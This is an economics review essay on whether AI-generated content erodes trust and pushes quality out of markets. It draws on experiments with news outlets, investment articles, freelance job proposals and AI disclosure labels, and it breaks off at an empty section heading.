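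The alarm caused by a single quiz does not seem to have lasted. In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference between the AI and control groups in concern about misinformation or trust in any outlet. These respondents gave the SZ an average trust score of 2.997 out of 3, so trust in it had little room to differ between the groups. People encounter slop repeatedly, though, which could either sustain their worry or make them used to it.

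A second trial with the SZ may settle some of this. Its registry entry, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025), describes about 150,000 subscribers split into three equal groups. One group received an email with an article and quiz that teach readers to spot deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. Another received an email with a link to an ordinary SZ article, and the third received no email. The trial ended in October 2025, but the entry lists no results. With 50,000 people in each group, the margin of error for retention would be about a quarter of the first trial's. However, many subscribers will have ignored the email, which would make any effect look smaller.

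A trusted outlet can also lose its advantage if readers suspect it of using AI. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article from The Conversation, a site on which academics write for the public. Some saw it with the original agency photograph, and others with an AI image of the same scene. Participants could then sign up for the site's newsletter. However, the choice of picture made little difference to the sign-up rate, which ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups.

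Whether people signed up was more closely related to what they believed about the picture. Among those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% thought AI had made it, almost the same share as among those who saw the AI image without a label. People who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up and thought less of the site, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues asked about the picture only after the sign-up decision, so some people may have called it AI because they already disliked the article. If suspicion did cause the difference, an honest outlet can lose readers over fakes it never published. In the model, readers would treat its α as close to 1, however carefully it checked its pictures.

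### Warnings that make true news less believable

The SZ's readers judged outlets they knew, whereas *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge individual news stories. In November 2023, the study divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation, such as a fake report that a court had convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched a video on making art with the same programs, including a poem about a car made of potatoes. The control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four false ones made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

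The disinformation video raised the odds that people would call a story fake by 16%, or about four percentage points, since opinions were split almost evenly. The increase was about the same for genuine and false stories, and the video did not make people better at telling them apart. The control group scored barely better than chance.

So a warning about AI fakes can damage belief in honest reporting, as the third premise of the lemons argument requires, but the evidence is not strong. That result comes from counting each of roughly 7,200 ratings separately, although every person gave eight. When Tulin and colleagues gave each person a single score for the tendency to answer "fake", the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The art video's effect was also too similar to the disinformation video's to show that the warning about politics mattered.

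Better teaching may avoid this loss of trust. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five ways of teaching 1,200 Americans to recognise deepfake images, such as showing them common flaws or letting them practise with feedback. Detection improved by up to 13 percentage points, and trust in real images did not fall. The Canadian video told people that fakes exist but not how to spot them. The SZ's quiz was more like the Canadian video, and it also lowered trust.

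Tulin and colleagues did not let participants choose where to get their news, so their experiment measures belief but not demand. In the SZ experiment, belief fell while demand for the paper rose. Someone who doubts headlines in general may turn to a paper she trusts or stop reading about politics, and the Canadian results are consistent with either response.

### AI articles on an investment site

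Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analyses of companies, is a rare case of a market where AI content spread and then largely disappeared. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises a study by Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou of about 76,000 articles on the site. Using AI-text detectors, they found that the share of articles written with AI rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5% after ChatGPT's launch. The share dropped steeply after the site began treating AI use as plagiarism in 2023 and enforced a ban.

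Investors responded less to the AI articles than to human-written ones. Bradshaw and his colleagues compared trading in a company's shares in the ten minutes before and after an article about it appeared. Trading volume rose by 15.6% after a human-written article and by 8.0% after an AI-assisted one. AI articles also drew fewer comments, and the site's editors picked them less often as the day's best. Investors responded more to AI articles by contributors with at least 18 months on the site than to those by people who had joined just after ChatGPT came out.

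These results count against the second premise, because investors seem either to have noticed a difference in quality within minutes or to have relied on the contributor's name. They had money at stake, and many read such analyses every day, so they were probably better judges than the average customer of an online bookshop.

Under a lemons effect, trading would respond less to human articles while AI articles were common, and the response would recover after the ban. The institute's account reports no such pattern, but it would have been hard to detect. If an AI article was worth about half as much as a human one, as the trading figures suggest, then a 13.5% share of AI articles lowered the average article's value by about 7%. Readers who could not tell them apart would have had reason to discount human articles by only that much.

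The AI articles also did some good. Contributors who used AI published 33% more articles than those who did not, and some of the extra articles covered small companies that nobody had been writing about. At the peak, about 47% of companies had at least some coverage, up from about 40%. Bradshaw and his colleagues link this to a 5 to 6% rise in liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade a share without moving its price. A mediocre analysis of a neglected company can still be useful, much as AI ebooks seem to have helped readers who look beyond the most popular titles. The ban may therefore have deprived investors of some useful coverage, even though the articles it removed were worse on average.

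Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, also found AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha to be informative, because their optimism or pessimism helped predict share returns. On WallStreetBets, a rowdier investment forum on Reddit, people used AI more after surges of buying by small investors, and the researchers found signs that AI use distorted beliefs there. The paper's December 2025 version notes that the two sites have different rules and attract different users. Seeking Alpha has editors, so readers may have kept trusting its articles partly because somebody checked them.

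## Freelance hiring when polished writing stops showing effort

When an employer hires a stranger online, nobody screens the applicants first. Written proposals used to help, because someone who had read the job description closely enough to answer its details would probably take care over the job too. AI can now write such a proposal in seconds. This could start a lemons effect even if nobody's work gets worse, because employers who can no longer tell which freelancers are good would go back to paying a price based on average quality.

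### Why a signal must cost weak sellers more

A proposal shows ability only if weak workers find it harder to write than able ones do. The economist Michael Spence set out this condition in 1973, using education as his example. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The test works because killing a lion is much harder for weak people than for tough ones, and it stops working when the tribe gets guns.

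Suppose half the programmers who apply for a small job are good and half are weak. A good programmer's work is worth $150 to the employer, and a weak programmer's is worth $90. Good programmers have better offers elsewhere and want at least $130, while weak ones will accept $70. Each proposal has a one in ten chance of winning the job. Tailoring a proposal takes $1 worth of a good programmer's time and $8 worth of a weak one's, because the weak programmer has to look up many of the terms.

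If employers pay $150 to programmers who tailor their proposals and $90 to the rest, a good programmer will spend $1 on tailoring for a one in ten chance of a $20 profit, worth $2. A weak one would spend $8 for a one in ten chance of an extra $60, worth only $6. Only good programmers tailor, so employers are right to pay more for a tailored proposal.

AI then cuts the cost of tailoring a proposal to a few cents for everyone. Weak programmers start tailoring theirs too, so employers who receive a tailored proposal will pay only $120, the average value of the programmers' work. Good programmers won't work for that, so they leave and pay falls to $90. Employers end up with worse work, although every programmer is as good as before.

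AI can also do harm when it narrows the difference in cost between weak and good programmers without removing it. Suppose a tailored page now costs a weak programmer $3 and a good one 80 cents, and the weak programmer gains $6 by passing for a good one. One page no longer deters the weak programmer, so the good one has to write more than two to stand out. That costs the good programmer over $1.60, compared with $1 before AI. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that this extra effort can outweigh what AI saves, even if employers still identify every able worker.

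### What employers paid for tailored proposals

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether this happened on Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short digital jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. In April 2023, the site gave paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who used it.

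To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine questions. Five asked about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description and understood the goal. The other four, about skills, experience, English and tone, counted half as much. Proposals copied almost word for word from one of the worker's earlier proposals got no points for tailoring. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. The average was 5.2 before ChatGPT, while proposals from the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 in 2024.

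Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By 2024, the figure was $14.85. These estimates come from real hiring decisions on applications that employers had probably looked at. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each point fell more steeply, from about $9 to $3. Employers still placed some value on tailoring, although the paper's abstract suggests that they had stopped.

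Employers had good reason to value a proposal's score less. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point rise in the share of hired workers who finished the job with a five-star rating. In 2024, the score no longer predicted this outcome, but the time a worker had spent on the application still predicted it almost as well as before. Careful workers therefore still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

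Freelancers had spent an average of only a minute and a half reading about the job and writing each proposal. That was still enough to distinguish those who responded to the specific job from those who pasted in stock text.

### Workers who did not use the tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site from January to September 2023. It measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between a proposal and the job description. After the AI tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant) weakened by 52%.

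The link fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the others, some of which may have been written with ChatGPT. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence so far for the third premise, since people who wrote their own proposals seem to have lost part of the benefit because of what other applicants did. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than those who had not.

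Freelancers as a category did not lose value, however, even though good writing did. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, in pay or in the number of completed jobs, although they followed the market for only five months after the launch.

Employers relied more on reputation once polished proposals stopped showing effort. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation rose from about $28 to $46. This helps established workers, but most applicants on the site have never won a job there, and a good proposal was one of the few ways they could stand out.

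### Simulating a market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and fitted it only to data from before ChatGPT. Comparing 2022 with 2024 can't isolate how losing the signal affected hiring, because language models also changed how fast programmers work and which jobs employers post.

Each worker in the model has an ability and a minimum price for the job, and chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort is easier for able workers. Employers guess a worker's ability from the proposal, the bid and facts such as reputation and country. The site's records show how the chance of winning a job varied with bids and effort. If workers chose what was best for them given those chances, one can infer their abilities and minimum prices from their choices.

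The researchers then ran the market without proposals. They kept workers, jobs and employers' preferences the same, so any difference comes from the loss of the signal. The table's last column gives the change recorded on the site from before to after ChatGPT's release.

| Outcome | Simulated | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs going to the ablest fifth of workers | −19% | unknown |
| Jobs going to the least able fifth | +14% | unknown |
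| Average winning bid | −4.9% | −4.6% |
| Share of jobs that employers filled | −1.5% | −3% |
| Workers' gains after costs | −4% | unknown |
| Employers' gains after pay | up by less than 1% | unknown |
| Total gains | −1% | unknown |

When employers can't see ability, they choose more on price. Able workers then lose jobs, partly because they tend to have higher minimum prices. Those with the highest minimum prices lose the most, winning 24% fewer jobs. Reputation does little to protect them, because the facts employers can see about a worker explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers get weaker workers but pay less, so they end up about as well off as before.

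The recorded fall in winning bids is only weak confirmation, because applications per job more than doubled over the same period, from 29 to 63, and that much extra competition could have lowered pay by itself.

The simulation probably exaggerates the loss of information, since it assumes that proposals become worthless, whereas employers in 2024 still paid something for tailored ones. It could also understate the damage, because the same workers keep applying in the model however little they earn. The simulated market is worse for able workers but barely smaller, though the model could not have shown a collapse.

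### When AI makes good sellers easier to spot

AI could also make experts easier to distinguish from novices if it helps experts more. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 7 out of 10 without AI and a novice's would score 5. If AI adds 3 points to the expert's pitch and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows from 2 points to 4. If it adds 1 point to the expert's and 3 to the novice's, both score 8 and nobody can tell them apart.

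Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, turn this into a model in which the quality of a pitch is

effort + expertise + AI boost + noise.

Whether AI makes pitches more informative depends on the covariance between expertise and the AI boost, which is positive if experts gain more than novices. A slightly positive covariance isn't enough, because the boost also varies between people for reasons unrelated to expertise, which adds noise. If expertise and the noise in pitches without AI each have a variance of 1, and the boost has a variance of 2, the covariance must exceed about 0.62, which is a correlation of about 0.44.

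In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote pitches for a job or a start-up, in one field they knew and one they didn't. They wrote each pitch first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing read the pitches, knowing which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike, and Cowgill and colleagues report that it increased evaluators' errors by 4 to 9%. The average result agrees with the Freelancer.com studies, but its size depends on the measure. The 4% is a rise in evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% comes from taking logarithms of their squared errors. The average squared error rose by only about 1%, which could be chance.

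The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Half of the pitches came from experts, so always answering "50%" would have given an average squared error of 0.25. Even without ChatGPT, the evaluators' error was higher, at 0.30. They rated experts slightly higher on average, but they were too confident in their guesses.

Evaluators thought 45% of the writers were experts whether or not ChatGPT had helped them, so they had not become more suspicious of the group as a whole, which a fall in category trust would require. But they said they would pay about $2 more per pitch, on top of $37, for a background check or market research.

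The exception was writers from countries where English is not the main language. Among them, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, perhaps because they already knew their field's English terms and could guide the program better. Evaluators' squared errors fell for this group on the logarithmic measure, but the group's difference from other writers on the measure of evaluators' uncertainty could be due to chance.

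A task with no obvious upper limit on quality may also help experts stand out. One example, from Benzell and Fradkin's episode, is a take-home data analysis for a job interview. AI helps everyone produce something decent, but someone who knows the subject can go much further. A cover letter, by contrast, soon reaches the point where it can't get much better.

### When recruiters ignore the polish

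Employers lose little if AI improves only the parts of an application they never relied on. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues report two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. The models also reduced grammatical errors but made the letters harder to read by using longer words.

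The recruiters who judged these letters did not know which applicants had used AI, according to *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs*, the registration of the second experiment. When recruiters learned about the AI use, they valued good human-written letters more. *Labor market signals* (2026), the version accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics, concludes that language models make letters less informative and may lead to worse matches between workers and jobs. The result about worse matches comes from a model, as does the one for Freelancer.com.

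### When it matters less whom the employer hires

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied another marketplace, Upwork, and found a change that the loss of a signal doesn't easily explain. They followed 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026. For each quarter, they measured how well a worker's profile and hourly rate predicted how many contracts the worker won. The profile included education, past jobs, skills and client ratings.

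After ChatGPT's release, the weight of this profile information fell by about 7.8% in the work most exposed to AI, compared with work that is not exposed. The weight of price rose by about 1.1%. If the only change had been that clients could no longer use proposals as a guide, they should have relied more on profiles, as employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation.

Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes freelancers' work more alike, so clients care less about whom they hire. They call this commoditization. It fits two other results: workers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage, and demand moved towards cheaper workers.

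If AI improves weak workers' output, it would reduce the risk of a lemons effect. In the programming example, suppose AI raises the value of a weak programmer's work from $90 to $130. The average is then $140, so good programmers who want at least $130 stay, even though employers can't identify them. AI may therefore make polished writing useless as a signal while also reducing employers' need for one.

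The Upwork data don't show which effect is stronger. Siddiq and Zhang did not see proposals, and they took most of the profile information from a March 2026 snapshot, which may differ from what clients saw earlier. The sample includes only workers who were active in 2022 and still had a visible profile in 2026, so it leaves out newcomers and anyone who had closed their account. Those two groups matter most for the fourth premise.

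### What this means for books and other goods

Nataliya Wright, one of Cowgill's co-authors, told Columbia Business School that their findings apply to nearly any field "where persuasion and expertise intersect", including sales. Covers, product photographs and descriptions are all meant to persuade, and they used to take some effort to make.

Unlike a tailored proposal, a professional book cover costs good and bad authors the same, but it can still be a costly signal if it earns more for a good author. Suppose a cover costs $400 and attracts 100 buyers, each of whom brings the author $3. If the book is bad, sales end there and the author loses $100. If it is good, those readers recommend it to 200 others who also buy it, and the author makes $500. Only the good author therefore pays for a cover. Once AI can make one for a dollar, both authors have one, and readers can no longer use it to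 tell their books apart.

The old cost of a cover was an even greater obstacle to mass production. At $400 each, covers for the 456 titles that Reimers and Waldfogel found under one author's name would have cost $182,400.

A product photograph used to show that the product existed, because a seller had to have a lamp to photograph one. Sellers can now generate the picture before making or stocking anything. This matters most for goods from unknown shops, where the buyer can't inspect the product until it arrives.

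Shoppers are still better protected than employers in some ways. A reader can sample a finished ebook before buying it, but an employer has to choose a freelancer before the work exists. Galdin suggests that employers get a similar sample by hiring a freelancer for the first tenth of a job, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Book reviews also describe the same product the next buyer will get, while a freelancer's reviews describe other jobs.

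Cowgill and colleagues warn that online ratings may also have become less informative, because they tend to rise over time, especially where both sides rate each other in public. Clients and freelancers do this on Freelancer.com. Authors don't rate their readers, so readers have less reason to give generous ratings.

Readers' use of human-written books has held up, which suggests that the loss of covers as a signal has not yet hurt human authors much overall. The average could still hide a loss among newcomers. A first novel has no reviews, so its cover, description and sample have to attract its first readers, and AI can now make any book's cover and description look professional.

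## Theory and experiments on whether an AI label restores trust

Buyers can no longer judge from a proposal or a book cover how much care went into the work, but sellers still know whether they used AI, and a shop or a government can require them to disclose it. In Akerlof's model, good products lose value because buyers cannot tell them from poor ones, so a label that separates the two should raise the price of the good ones.

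### How a label could keep good sellers in the market

The flooded catalogue in the worked example had 80 good items among 200. Buyers would pay 4.6 for any item, so sellers of good items, who need 6, left. Suppose sellers made 70 of the items without AI, and 60 of those are good. The other 130 are AI-made, and 20 of those are good because some people use AI with care. An honest AI label separates the catalogue into these two groups.

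| Part of the catalogue | Items | Good items | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, without labels | 200 | 80 | 4.6 |
| Unlabelled items, made without AI | 70 | 60 | 8.7 |
| Items with an AI label | 130 | 20 | 2.4 |

The 60 good sellers who work without AI now stay. If the 20 who use AI well also need a price of 6, they leave, but they would have left anyway at a price of 4.6. In a shop with less slop and a shared price of 6.5, they would stay without a label but leave if a label lowered their price below 6.

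The rescue requires sellers to label their work honestly and buyers to mark it down by about the right amount. Both are doubtful.

### Unravelling

Economic theory gives one reason to expect sellers to be honest about quality even when no rule requires it. Suppose four sellers have items worth 10, 7, 4 and 1, and each can prove the item's value at no cost. If nobody does, buyers pay the average, 5.5. The seller of the best item therefore shows proof and gets 10. The other three items average 4, so the seller of the item worth 7 also shows proof. That leaves an average of 2.5, and the seller of the item worth 4 does the same. Only the seller of the worst item stays silent, and buyers can infer what it is worth. This is unravelling, the prediction that all sellers will reveal their quality because buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent. *When Market Unravelling Fails and Mandatory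 Disclosure Backfires* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2021) traces it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Unravelling starts when sellers with good news disclose it. With an AI label, the sellers who used AI have to disclose it, which many buyers consider bad news, so a product looks better without the label. Unravelling would require every seller who avoids AI to prove it, and buyers would then assume that the rest had used it. But any seller can type "written by a human", and few buyers can check. Economists call such claims cheap talk, and they don't set off unravelling because sellers who used AI can make them too.

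Even sellers who can prove their products' quality often don't. Erlei and colleagues list ways sellers avoid full disclosure, such as publishing only flattering facts or burying the rest in complicated documents. They also cite research on food labels, which found that makers of healthier products tended to print nutrition facts voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often did not. Compulsory labels then shifted demand and left consumers better off. This is an encouraging precedent for compulsory AI labels, although an AI label describes how a product was made rather than what it contains.

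Bilancini and Boncinelli found another reason sellers may not volunteer a label, which applies when the label covers only a trait that tends to go with quality, such as "organic". In their model, buyers can also find out the quality itself with some effort. Sellers of poor products then have a strong reason to advertise the trait, because a reassured buyer may not bother to inspect. Buyers who understand this incentive distrust any seller who volunteers the label. If inspection is easy enough, all sellers might leave the label off.

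### An experiment with labels that state quality

The experiment by Erlei and colleagues, in which people could hand decisions to AI systems of varying quality, also tested how well labels work when many of the products on offer are poor. The products were the AI systems themselves, not things made with AI, and the labels described each system's quality. The 330 participants judged whether pictures of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They made ten decisions of each kind, with ten AI systems to choose from each time.

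The researchers set good systems to be right 90% of the time and lemons to be right 15% of the time, and made three, six or nine of the ten systems lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons, because a system can do well in a test and badly in use. The last column of the table follows from these figures.

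| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly picked system is right | Chance if its score is high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. By that standard, participants should have used AI in every round with three lemons and in none with nine. With six lemons, whether they should have used AI depended on the score.

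The scores helped participants choose better systems, but participants still used AI too little when there were few lemons and too much when there were many. The odds of picking a lemon fell by about 91% with three lemons in the pool, 60% with six and 55% with nine. Participants gave 1.2 more right answers per ten rounds with three lemons and 0.8 more with six, but the gain with nine could be due to chance. Those who saw scores and faced six lemons did almost as well as those who faced three without scores. An incomplete label can therefore undo much of the harm from extra lemons, until lemons dominate the market.

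A further 30 participants saw everything relevant about each system. Nine of their ten systems were lemons, but they could identify the good one with certainty. They almost never picked a lemon, but they missed about five right answers out of 30 on average because they were reluctant to hand over more than about 58% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI caused this reluctance, but they did not test which.

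These results support labels of quality more than labels of origin. Only lemons had low accuracy scores, so participants lost nothing by avoiding every system with a low score. An AI label also applies to good work by careful people who use AI. The experiment had fixed payoffs and no real sellers, so it cannot show whether good sellers would return to a market once it had labels.

### What people lose by admitting that they used AI

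In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted others less for admitting AI use. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This drop in trust, an example of the disclosure penalty, appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and under different wordings of the admission. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to people seeing AI use as less legitimate than doing the work oneself.

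These experiments measured trust in whoever used AI, which can fall even if people's opinion of the product doesn't change. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which an AI label did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text, but made them think its creator was less qualified and less hard-working. A lower opinion of the creator might not affect sales of a product manual, but it probably matters more for a memoir.

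For art, an AI label lowers people's opinion of the work itself. Dibia cites a study in which 565 people liked the same paintings less, and found them less beautiful, when researchers presented them as AI-made. The results for news are mixed. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) had 1,483 Americans read an AI-written story about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Readers who saw an AI label trusted the story less but judged it no less accurate or fair. The drop in trust was concentrated among people who already trusted news most, so a trusted newspaper may have more to lose from an AI label than an outlet that readers already doubt.

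NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises research in which advertisements made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts, but telling people about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the 31.5% figure comes from a field test.

The penalty can also extend from the advertisement to the product. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports research in which people took the disclosure as a sign of little effort and assumed that the product was poor too. Click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points. The drop was larger for handmade goods and smaller when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines. A jeweller who uses AI for an advertisement might therefore lose customers who would have liked the jewellery.

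### When buyers believe the AI more

A label can also reduce purchases without making anyone distrust AI. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 152,634 shoppers on a large Asian car-sales site, where the average car cost about $62,000. Most shoppers saw a summary of other customers' reviews. Depending on the group, the summary listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and it had either no label or one attributing it to AI or to a human editor.

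| Groups of about 22,000 shoppers | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2,164 | 38 |
| Only strengths, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Only strengths, AI label | 1,768 | 87 |

The AI label increased enquiries but cut purchases by almost half when weaknesses were listed. It made little difference to purchases when only strengths were listed. Choi and colleagues think shoppers assumed that an AI had gone through every review, so they took both the praise and the criticism more seriously. The label's effects were stronger on cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation. The explanation is still a guess about what shoppers were thinking, and 38 purchases are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. But ordinary distrust of AI would have made shoppers discount the criticism,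 and they seem to have given it more weight.

### Where the penalty is small or absent

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant penalty for an AI label. The study gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human expert or nobody. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the argument persuaded people, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. Readers can judge an argument from its text, but people deciding whether to click on an advertisement know much less about what it offers.

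High quality can also outweigh the penalty. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants preferred AI advertisements to human ones 59.1% of the time overall, even though recognising an advertisement as AI-made lowered that preference by 21.2 percentage points. On the stock-image site, new AI pictures also sold about as readily as others despite their labels, perhaps because a business that needs a picture of a tennis ball doesn't care who made it.

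*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI in general. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably than to humans. If one person rated an AI version and another rated a human version, the AI version would get the lower rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. The aversion has shrunk, and in recent studies it is close to zero for judgements of performance or competence. It is also smaller in more realistic experiments.

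The 31.5% drop in clicks shows that realistic tests can still find a large penalty. An average over chatbots, advisers and other uses of AI is also a poor guide to how readers will treat a labelled novel. The penalty seems largest where people value the maker's effort, as with art and handmade goods, and smallest where they want something that works and can judge it for themselves. If so, a label reduces demand most in the creative markets where slop has caused the most alarm, and would protect human makers there from AI competition even when the AI work was just as good.

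### The reward for hiding

The advertising results show why honesty about AI use is hard to sustain. By NYU Stern's figures, if a human-made advertisement gets 100 clicks, an AI-made one could get up to 119 if the advertiser doesn't disclose the use of AI, and about 82 if it does. *AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion views of display advertisements, found that AI-made images drew more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they did not "look like AI". TUM, the Technical University of Munich, reports that people thought about 59% of the AI advertisements might be human-made.

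Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when someone else exposes AI use than when the user admits it, so hiding it is a gamble. If a seller would lose 10 points of trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed, hiding loses less trust on average unless the risk of exposure is above 50%. A slop seller with a disposable pen name has hardly any trust to lose, so they have less reason to be honest than an established author.

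Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a model of this choice. Creators can work without AI, use it openly or use it and hide it. Viewers value a labelled item at only a fraction f of its real quality, and f varies from 0 to 1 between creators, because some audiences mind AI more than others. If v is the quality of AI work, r the platform's share of revenue, and δc the cost of working with AI, a creator who discloses earns

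(1 − r)fv − δc.

A creator who hides AI use earns

(1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc,

where β is the chance of detection, k the further loss of trust after detection, and p the penalty. An undetected item earns as much as if viewers had no objection to AI.

Suppose human work has a quality of 1 and costs 0.5 to make, while AI work has a quality of 0.9 and costs 0.1. The platform takes 30% of revenue. It detects 60% of hidden AI use, and detection reduces an item's remaining value by a fifth. The table compares three policies using the model's equations.

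| Policy | Work without AI | Hide AI use | Disclose AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform labels what it detects, no duty to disclose | 13% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Duty to disclose, no penalty | 16% | 61% | 23% |
| Duty to disclose, penalty of 0.23 | 48% | 0% | 52% |

A duty to disclose AI use achieves little without a penalty, because most creators use AI and say nothing. A penalty equal to about a quarter of what a human-made item earns is enough to stop them from doing this. Average quality rises from 0.91 under the first policy to 0.95 under the third, but creators' total profit falls by about 17%. Wu and colleagues prove that the fall in profit holds generally in their model. The duty can raise average quality only while AI work is worse than human work, because after that it discourages the better product.

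Platforms in the model also have less incentive to enforce the rules as AI improves, because penalties and labels then reduce the revenue they share in. This is a reason not to rely on shops to police labels voluntarily. However, the model leaves out the main benefit a label should bring, which is restoring trust in unlabelled work. Its viewers discount only items that are labelled or detected as AI and never suspect the rest, so honest human creators have no lost trust for a label to restore.

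Imperfect enforcement can drive out careful AI users while slop sellers stay. In the catalogue of 200 items, an unlabelled item sells for 8.7 and a labelled one for 2.4. If the shop catches and removes half of the unlabelled AI items, each one earns 4.35 on average. This is still more than 2.4, so a slop seller with almost no costs will leave the label off. A careful AI user who spends 6 on each item loses money with or without a label, and leaves. Closing the whole account of anyone caught, as the stock-image site does, deters a seller with hundreds of items more than removing individual items does.

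A study of a digital art platform suggests that better detection can also backfire. Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, compared behaviour before and after two rule changes. When the platform made AI labels compulsory, fewer artists evaded them. When it then began to label works automatically, using data stored in the image files, evasion rose again as artists learned how the predictable system worked. Works without a label also gained engagement and sales, so a more credible scheme can give sellers more reason to evade it.

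Platforms can at least avoid adding to the penalty for disclosure. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that YouTube promises not to limit videos' reach or earnings because their makers disclosed AI use, and that Spotify does not rank music lower for responsible disclosure. These promises reduce the disincentive to disclose, but they also mean that the label alone does nothing to relieve congestion, since disclosed slop stays as prominent as before.

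### What buyers conclude from a missing label

When a platform puts warnings on only some items, people find the others more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. It may not be universal, since Wu and colleagues cite a study of news labels in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility.

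On an honest platform, buyers are right to trust unlabelled items more, and this trust is how the label helps human makers. It becomes a mistake when many AI sellers leave the label off. Suppose half of the good AI sellers in the catalogue and half of the bad ones do this. The unlabelled part then has 135 items, of which 70 are good, and the average one is worth 5.7 to a buyer. Buyers who take a missing label as proof of human work still pay 8.7 and lose 3 per purchase on average. If they learn from this, the price falls to 5.7, and the good human makers whom the label was meant to help can no longer cover their costs.

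Labels could also make buyers more suspicious by reminding them that the shop contains AI work. The Replicant Effect appeared only when people believed a set mixed human and AI writing, and buyers learn of such a mixture when a shop labels its AI work. Unlabelled sellers could then gain or lose, depending on how complete buyers think the labelling is. The art platform's sales suggest that they gain, at least when the platform applies labels automatically. But these results come from comparisons over time, and other changes at the platform could have contributed.

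### Whether origin can stand in for quality

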